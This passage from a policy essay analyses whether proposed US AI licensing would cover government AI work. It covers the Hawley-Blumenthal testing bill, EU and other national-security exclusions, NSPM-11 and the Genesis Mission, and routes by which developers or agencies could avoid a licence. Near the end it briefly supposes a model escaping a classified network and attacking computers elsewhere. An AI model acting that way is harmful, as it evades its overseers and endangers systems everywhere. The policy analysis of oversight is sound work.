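Two years later they introduced a more detailed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which gives the work to the Department of Energy (DOE). DOE would have 90 days to set up a programme for testing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever DOE needed for the tests, possibly including their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that didn't cooperate couldn't release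 its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

This is close to a licence, but the bill doesn't let DOE forbid a release because a model did badly in its tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release the model the next day. DOE might still gain some practical control by asking for more material, since a developer that failed to provide it would be breaking the law. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" and expected active regulation to follow.

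The bill makes that outcome more likely by requiring DOE to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight. The plan must recommend "certification procedures, licensing requirements, and regulatory oversight structures". The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill has no national-security exclusion, but its definitions leave a gap for government developers. It covers a "person" who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". It doesn't define "person", and the Supreme Court normally presumes that the word excludes the federal government. An intelligence agency training a model for its own analysts could also argue that the model isn't for use in commerce, because the agency isn't selling anything.

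"Deploy" is also defined narrowly, as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so an agency that used its own model in secret would not be deploying it under this definition. The release ban would not cover private companies' internal use either, but a company building a model for commerce would still have to join the testing programme once it started a training run.

A company that sold a model to the Pentagon would probably be covered, since a sale to the government is still commerce and delivery transfers the model to someone else. It is less clear whether DOE's own site contractors would be covered. Triad National Security, which runs Los Alamos, is a private company and therefore a "person". If Triad trained a large model there for weapons research and DOE kept the model, Triad could argue that the model was never for use in commerce. That argument, if accepted, would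 have roughly the same result as the nuclear exemption.

### DOE as builder and evaluator

DOE is in several respects a sensible place to test dangerous models, because it has powerful computers, staff with security clearances and long experience with classified work. A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, cited the more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the department's 17 national laboratories, and NNSA's computing programme for maintaining nuclear weapons, as reasons for DOE to take a leading role in AI.

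A department that takes a leading role in developing AI would have a conflict of interest when it tested other developers' models, because it would have its own models and partners to protect. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated civilian reactors, before Congress broke it up.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does little to manage the conflict. Under it, DOE would arrange independent outside assessments and blind tests, in which the testers don't know whose model they have, but only "to the extent feasible". The bill doesn't separate the testers from the laboratories that build AI, require another agency to test DOE's own models, or restrict what the department may do with the weights and code it collects. A developer could reasonably worry that its secrets would reach a laboratory working on a rival system.

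The bill also asks DOE to give Congress proposals for dealing with superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". If the government took over the most advanced projects, DOE would be an obvious candidate to run them, and licensing rules that covered only private commerce would not apply to the projects Congress considered most dangerous.

The bill was introduced on September 29, 2025, and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. The bill's text is still worth attention because a future licensing bill could easily reuse its definition of a developer and its choice of agency.

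### The scope clauses compared

| Instrument | Trigger | Exclusion | Contractors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Marketing, supplying or using AI in the EU | Exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes | Excluded for those purposes | Supplier or user at first, then regulators and courts |
| Council of Europe convention | AI activities that could affect rights, democracy or the rule of law | National defence entirely; national security at each country's choice | Covered when acting for public authorities, with the same exceptions | Each country, within international law |
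| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI that affects the Korean market or users | AI solely for defence or security | Not settled by the wording summarized above | The President, by decree |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | No general exclusion, but allowances for federal activity and contracts | Covered unless a federal contract strictly conflicts | Developer at first, then the attorney general and courts |
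| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A "person" building a model of that size for commerce | None stated; agencies probably aren't "persons" | Probably covered when they sell a model | No procedure; DOE and courts would interpret the terms |

### Are the exclusions justified?

The EU had a strong legal reason for its exclusion. Its treaties leave national security to each member state, so EU legislators had limited power to regulate it. Recital 24 adds that international law is a better framework for AI in warfare, and that national-security work has its own operational needs and national rules. Revealing how an intelligence system chooses its targets could also help those targets avoid it.

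The sovereignty argument explains why the EU exempted military AI, but it is no reason for national parliaments to do the same. Any member state could regulate its own military AI through an independent body. The argument about international law is also incomplete, because the laws of war govern how armed forces may use a weapon against other people but don't provide an inspector to check, before use, whether a model does what its operators intend.

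Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, disputes that military AI is unregulated. He told Besliu (2026), in *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, that procurement, certification and operational standards are in effect compulsory for defence systems. This is a fair correction, because a ministry can reject a product that fails its tests, and a supplier that wants the contract has to fix it. But the ministry that sets the standard also wants the system, as DOE does with its weapons contractors.

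The AI Act already accommodates some secrecy. It lets police forces register certain high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see, and legislators could have tried something similar for the less sensitive parts of national-security work. Britain's security-cleared inspectors at Aldermaston show that a civil regulator can examine secret work without disclosing it. Neither example proves that outside review would suit a battlefield system that changes every week, which is probably the hardest case for critics of the exclusions.

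Some of those critics think the EU exclusion is unlawful as well as unwise. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about phone and internet records, that the national-security exception covers purely governmental activity. Once a government makes private companies take part in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies. Vogiatzoglou argued in Verfassungsblog that the Act contradicts this by excluding private operators too. Her argument is plausible, but the ruling concerned duties on telecommunications companies, and the court hasn't decided whether its reasoning applies to a contractor that builds an AI system for an army.

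Deciding what counts as national security is difficult, even for people acting in good faith. The court treats a threat to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, while public security covers more general and lasting risks. A supplier can't easily apply that distinction years before anyone uses the product. The meaning of "military" is also unclear. While the Act was being negotiated, ECNL (2022) asked whether the word would cover peacekeeping, conflict prevention and rebuilding after a war.

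The other complaint is that when a military system moves to civilian use, regulators check it only after the important decisions have been made. By then, its developers may have trained it on classified or biased data and kept few of the records that civilian rules require. Aljosa Ajanovic, of the digital rights group EDRi, told Besliu that safeguards should therefore apply while the military is still developing and using the system. The Act formally covers the later civilian use, but in practice this depends on somebody telling the regulator that the purpose has changed.

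Governments have also cited national security in cases that had little to do with it. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes a Spanish program, BOSCO, that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a civil-society group, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018, and the government refused, partly on national-security grounds. Serbia's government gave the same reason for withholding its social-benefits algorithm from the country's equality commissioner.

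Both disputes show how broadly officials may interpret "national security" when nobody promptly checks their claims. Spain's Supreme Court rejected the government's argument and ordered it to give Civio access to the code in 2025, seven years after the request. The disputes don't show that any government has misused the AI Act's exclusion, because they were about access to information under older laws.

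## Whether an AI licence would reach government AI projects

Nobody in the United States needs a licence to train an AI model, so government projects do not yet need an exemption. If Congress created a licence, whether it covered government projects would depend partly on the wording of the statute and partly on how the government gets its AI. DOE trains models of its own, while the military and the intelligence agencies are under orders to look first to commercial ones.

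### What the government is building and buying

The best-documented project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) directs the Secretary of Energy to set up and run a computing platform around DOE's supercomputers. Researchers will use the platform to train scientific models on federal data and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

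DOE chose 297 projects for funding in the first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Some of the work is secret, since NNSA is responsible for classified AI development (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). But the order calls for models of particular scientific fields, not a general-purpose system to rival those of the leading companies.

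Military and intelligence agencies also use the companies' models. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Earlier that year OpenAI had agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for the three nuclear weapons laboratories. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay", in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies may build their own models where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

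A government-run project to build the most advanced general-purpose AI is still only a proposal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build such AI in November 2024. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require DOE to study nationalization. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), saying that China would detect such a project and might sabotage it. Trump's order also compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but only in urgency and ambition.

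### The rules agencies set for themselves

NSPM-11, now the main presidential memorandum on national-security AI, requires agencies to test their systems and make sure people can monitor and correct them. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence write the standard test methods, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance. Models need no approval from outside the executive branch, and nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum.

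Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) instead sees a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and an order on AI security from the same week. Both readings have some basis, because Trump ordered testing but assigned it to the same agencies he was telling to hurry. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

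The memorandum also shows how easily a President can replace such rules. It cancelled its Biden-era predecessor and the accompanying guidance, which had banned agencies from certain uses of AI. The White House budget office and a committee on national security systems had 90 days to write a new governance policy, which could restore some of those limits.

The budget office's 2025 memorandum M-25-21 already sets rules for ordinary agencies. An agency must test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it, though the agency's own officials can grant waivers. The rules don't cover national security systems. Trump asked for the new policy to stay close to these rules "to the extent appropriate", which leaves plenty of room to depart from them.

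The National Security Agency (NSA) provides something closer to inspection by a sister agency. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, its director acts as "National Manager" for the security of these systems across the government. But the job is cybersecurity, so it is much better suited to checking whether an intruder could steal a model than whether the model is dangerous. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which is one of the biggest users.

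Inspectors general can investigate afterwards. They work inside the departments they audit but also report to Congress. The Secretary of Defense can legally block an audit to protect national security, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, and a federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law. Congressional committees are more powerful than any inspector general because they can question officials in closed session and withhold funding, but they don't review individual models.

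Genesis has internal checks. Its teams attack their own systems to find weaknesses, according to Gil, the DOE official in charge, in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The Energy Secretary must also report to the President each year on the platform's capabilities, partnerships and results. Trump's order sets security requirements but does not require outside review of whether the models are safe. The Institute for Law & AI saw the project as a chance to modernize oversight of research that could be used for good or harm, especially in biology. At present, a robotic laboratory that handled anthrax would need a select agent registration, but the model that designed its experiments would not.

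### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

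The accord doesn't bind the government's own work, even morally. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its premise that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". An agency isn't a company and has no board of directors to form a committee from. The duties might still cover a model that a signatory trained for the Pentagon. But the signatory's auditor would need a security clearance to examine that model, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no government-appointed auditor.

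Companies have since added a deadline, promising to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee that will judge compliance should meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October, doesn't fill the gap. It coordinates federal policy and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter also calls for ways the government could respond better to hacks and other incidents, but only under existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It therefore has no new power to stop anyone. It told AI laboratories to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

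The Force could recommend that agencies report their own incidents too. But its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Both oversee organizations that use AI, and the Force reports to the President and his chief of staff.

### One training run, four routes around a licence

Suppose Congress required a licence from an independent body before any "person" trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, like the sponsors of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, said nothing about government agencies. Suppose also that someone plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run would take

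3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 87 days. A commercial developer would need a licence before starting.

An intelligence agency could do the same run with its own employees. It probably wouldn't count as a "person", so it would need no licence, just as the Navy needs none for its submarine reactors. The main obstacle is that few agencies have engineers who can manage such a run. Trump has told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit them.

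The agency could instead hire a contractor, as NNSA does to run Pantex. Companies and universities run all but one of DOE's 17 national laboratories, so a contractor would most likely develop a large Genesis model. A contractor is a "person", which gives a licensing body a stronger basis for regulating it than for regulating the agency. In nuclear law, Congress removed that basis by exempting work done under contract with the government. A contractor would avoid AI licensing only if the statute included a similar exemption or defined commerce narrowly.

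A company could also train a model under a licence and then alter it for classified use. Anthropic has already released models for national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. If the alteration took 1 percent of the computing used in the original training, it would need 3 × 10²⁴ operations and take about 21 hours on the same chips. This is far below the threshold, so a licensing requirement based only on the size of a training run would not cover it.

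The closest nuclear precedent for this is the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee, which generates electricity and also makes tritium for warheads. The reactor stayed under NRC licensing despite its weapons purpose, and its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had to get the licence amended before it could put in the tritium-producing rods. An AI law could work the same way if it required developers to seek approval for important changes as well as for new models.

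Finally, a private developer could move its project under government authorization, as the reactor start-ups did. It would sign an agreement with DOE, do the run at a DOE site and describe it as research. DOE already has orders to develop standard partnership agreements for Genesis and policies for commercializing the results. The developer would still need an AI licence unless Congress let DOE's approval replace it.

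If Congress did, this would probably be the most damaging route, because a developer that gets government approval for a commercial product gives its competitors a reason to ask for the same. An agency that trains a secret model for its own analysts takes only one project out of licensing.

### How AI differs from a plutonium building

A director who closes PF-4, the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, stops the work there because no duplicate facility exists where it could continue. But an AI model's weights fit on a few drives, and an agency may keep a copy on a classified network. That copy would keep running even if a regulator suspended the developer's licence.

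NSPM-11 makes this problem worse. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The aim is to prevent a supplier from switching off a tool in the middle of an operation. But if a developer found that its model helps users build a biological weapon, and a regulator ordered a recall, the developer might be unable to carry it out on the agency's machines.

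Because an AI model can be copied, inspectors could test a copy on separate computers while the original stays in use. This weakens a common complaint about outside review, that it interrupts urgent work.

Government AI would be harder to exempt from licensing than the nuclear weapons plants were, because private companies dominate AI development. The government owned the nuclear industry before private companies joined it, so Congress designed licensing for the new companies and let the weapons plants keep regulating themselves. In AI the companies came first, and agencies depend on their models. Licensing developers would therefore cover the original training of most systems that the military uses, even if it missed later changes to them.

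That advantage would shrink if a government laboratory caught up. The companies also depend on the government's goodwill. The administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The executive branch can already stop a private developer, and no outside body has the same power over it.

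Large training runs are fairly easy to notice. If each of the 100,000 chips in the example drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would need 140 megawatts, and the electricity company and the chip supplier would know about it. Using or altering the finished model takes much less equipment. A licence is therefore easier to enforce before a large run than after it, when somebody may already have copied or changed the model.

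The risks from government AI also don't fall mainly on the people who live nearby. States fought for power over DOE's waste because mercury and solvents were in their creeks. A model that escaped from a classified network could attack computers anywhere, so no governor, or anyone else, has a particular incentive to demand an inspector beforehand.

The last difference is that DOE's accident analysis produces a radiation dose that anyone with clearance can compare with 25 rem, while there is no agreed measure of the chance that an AI agent will break into other computers. This makes an agency's approval of its own model harder to challenge, though an outside licensing body would also have to rely on judgement.

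### Licensing the activity, whoever owns it

The most direct remedy is to license the activity, regardless of who owns the project. Congress could require a licence for any large training run or major alteration and define "person" to include federal agencies, as it did for select agents. A company could not then avoid the licence by moving its project to a government site.

To reach government projects, an AI licence would have to drop any test based on revenue. Anthropic's draft federal bill would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). An agency could meet the spending test, but the bill would cover it only if agencies counted as developers.

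In *The President's Power to Execute the Laws* (1994), the legal scholars Steven Calabresi and Saikrishna Prakash argued that the Constitution gives the President control of all federal law enforcement. On that view, Congress can't constitutionally let an independent commission forbid a model that the President has ordered for the armed forces. Letting the President dismiss the commissioners, as Trump dismissed one at the NRC, would reduce the constitutional problem but also make the licence a weaker safeguard.

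The objection is more convincing for a system in use on a battlefield than for a training run at a laboratory. Army laboratories have had to register for select agents for more than twenty years without visible damage to the President's command. In hard cases, Congress could leave the final decision with the President by allowing one-year presidential exemptions, as hazardous-waste law does.

### Cleared inspectors and the power to stop work

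Britain's civil inspectors at Aldermaston hold security clearances. Similarly, the NRC has long licensed and inspected two private factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, that make fuel for the US Navy's reactors, where much of the work is classified. An AI licensing body could hire cleared inspectors and have them run tests on the government agency's own computers, without removing the model weights.

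The President controls security clearances, so an administration could shut out an inspector by revoking a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said the President's power to control access to secrets comes from his role as commander in chief, and it refused to let a review board second-guess the Navy's denial of a clearance. Congress could give inspectors a legal right of access, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had one in 2026 and still couldn't get NNSA's engineering reviews.

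Qualified people are also scarce, and most work for the developers or the agencies. NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of outside AI experts to help the government. That reserve might supply inspectors if someone other than the agencies chose them.

Inspectors without the power to stop work would be in the Board's position. The usual objection to giving them that power is that it could slow the government's response in an emergency. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges and legislators should defer to the executive in emergencies, because it has better information and can act faster. If an outside body suspended a cyber-defence model during an attack, the suspension could do more harm than the model's flaws.

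Courts tend to defer to the military. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that a lower court had placed on Navy sonar exercises to protect whales, largely out of deference to the Navy's judgement about training.

A stop power written for companies would be hard to adapt to government projects, as Anthropic's draft bill shows. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt. It would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and could do so only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If it sought to halt a Pentagon model, the result would be the kind of lawsuit between two departments that the Justice Department has long opposed.

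Requiring a licence before training would avoid much of this. A delay would also do less harm at that stage, because no soldier yet depends on the model. For systems already in use, Congress could allow the outside body to order only short suspensions, which the President could lift in writing.

### Secrecy and reports to Congress

Congress could also allow only the head of an agency to refuse information to a regulator, and require each refusal to be in writing, for a limited time and on grounds listed in the statute. Trump has used a similar rule for agencies that want to keep working with a company that violates his AI policy. The agency head must personally report each exception, which lasts at most a year.

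But a senior official's signature proves little by itself. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Secretary of the Air Force claimed secrecy over a report on a bomber crash, and the Supreme Court, without reading the report, let the Air Force withhold it from the widows of three civilians killed in the crash. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the secret equipment on board.

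The government responds that harmless facts can add up to a secret, and that an outsider may not recognize which ones matter. A federal appeals court partly accepted this argument in 2005, when it refused to reopen the case because details about the bomber might have seemed sensitive at the time. The argument is a good reason to use reviewers who know the subject, but a weaker reason to have no reviewers at all. Having a judge or panel with security clearance read the disputed documents would be a better safeguard than requiring a more senior official's signature.

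Mandatory reports to Congress would be the easiest remedy to adopt. The Secretary of Energy already writes a yearly Genesis report for the President, and Congress could require a copy. The law professor Ashley Deeks suggested a stronger version in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023). The President must approve CIA covert action in writing, and the intelligence committees must be told about it. Congress could apply similar rules to the riskiest uses of AI, including uses of systems that agencies build for themselves.

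Here, too, the executive branch claims final authority over classified information. In 1998 Randolph Moss of the Justice Department told Congress that it could not authorize intelligence employees to give classified information to members of Congress without their superiors' approval. Congress still passed a whistleblower law that year, but the law requires employees to go to an inspector general first. A report to Congress may also do little in practice if few members can read it. The covert-action law lets the President limit some notices to eight members, who can't easily ask an engineer whether a test result is alarming. Such a report may do little except let the agency say later that Congress knew.

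Reports are more useful when Congress wants to act on them, and the next Congress may. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and have promised investigations and subpoenas. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already asked for hearings on NSPM-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. But some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. Without one, several committees could share oversight of a Genesis model for warhead design, and each might assume that another was watching it.
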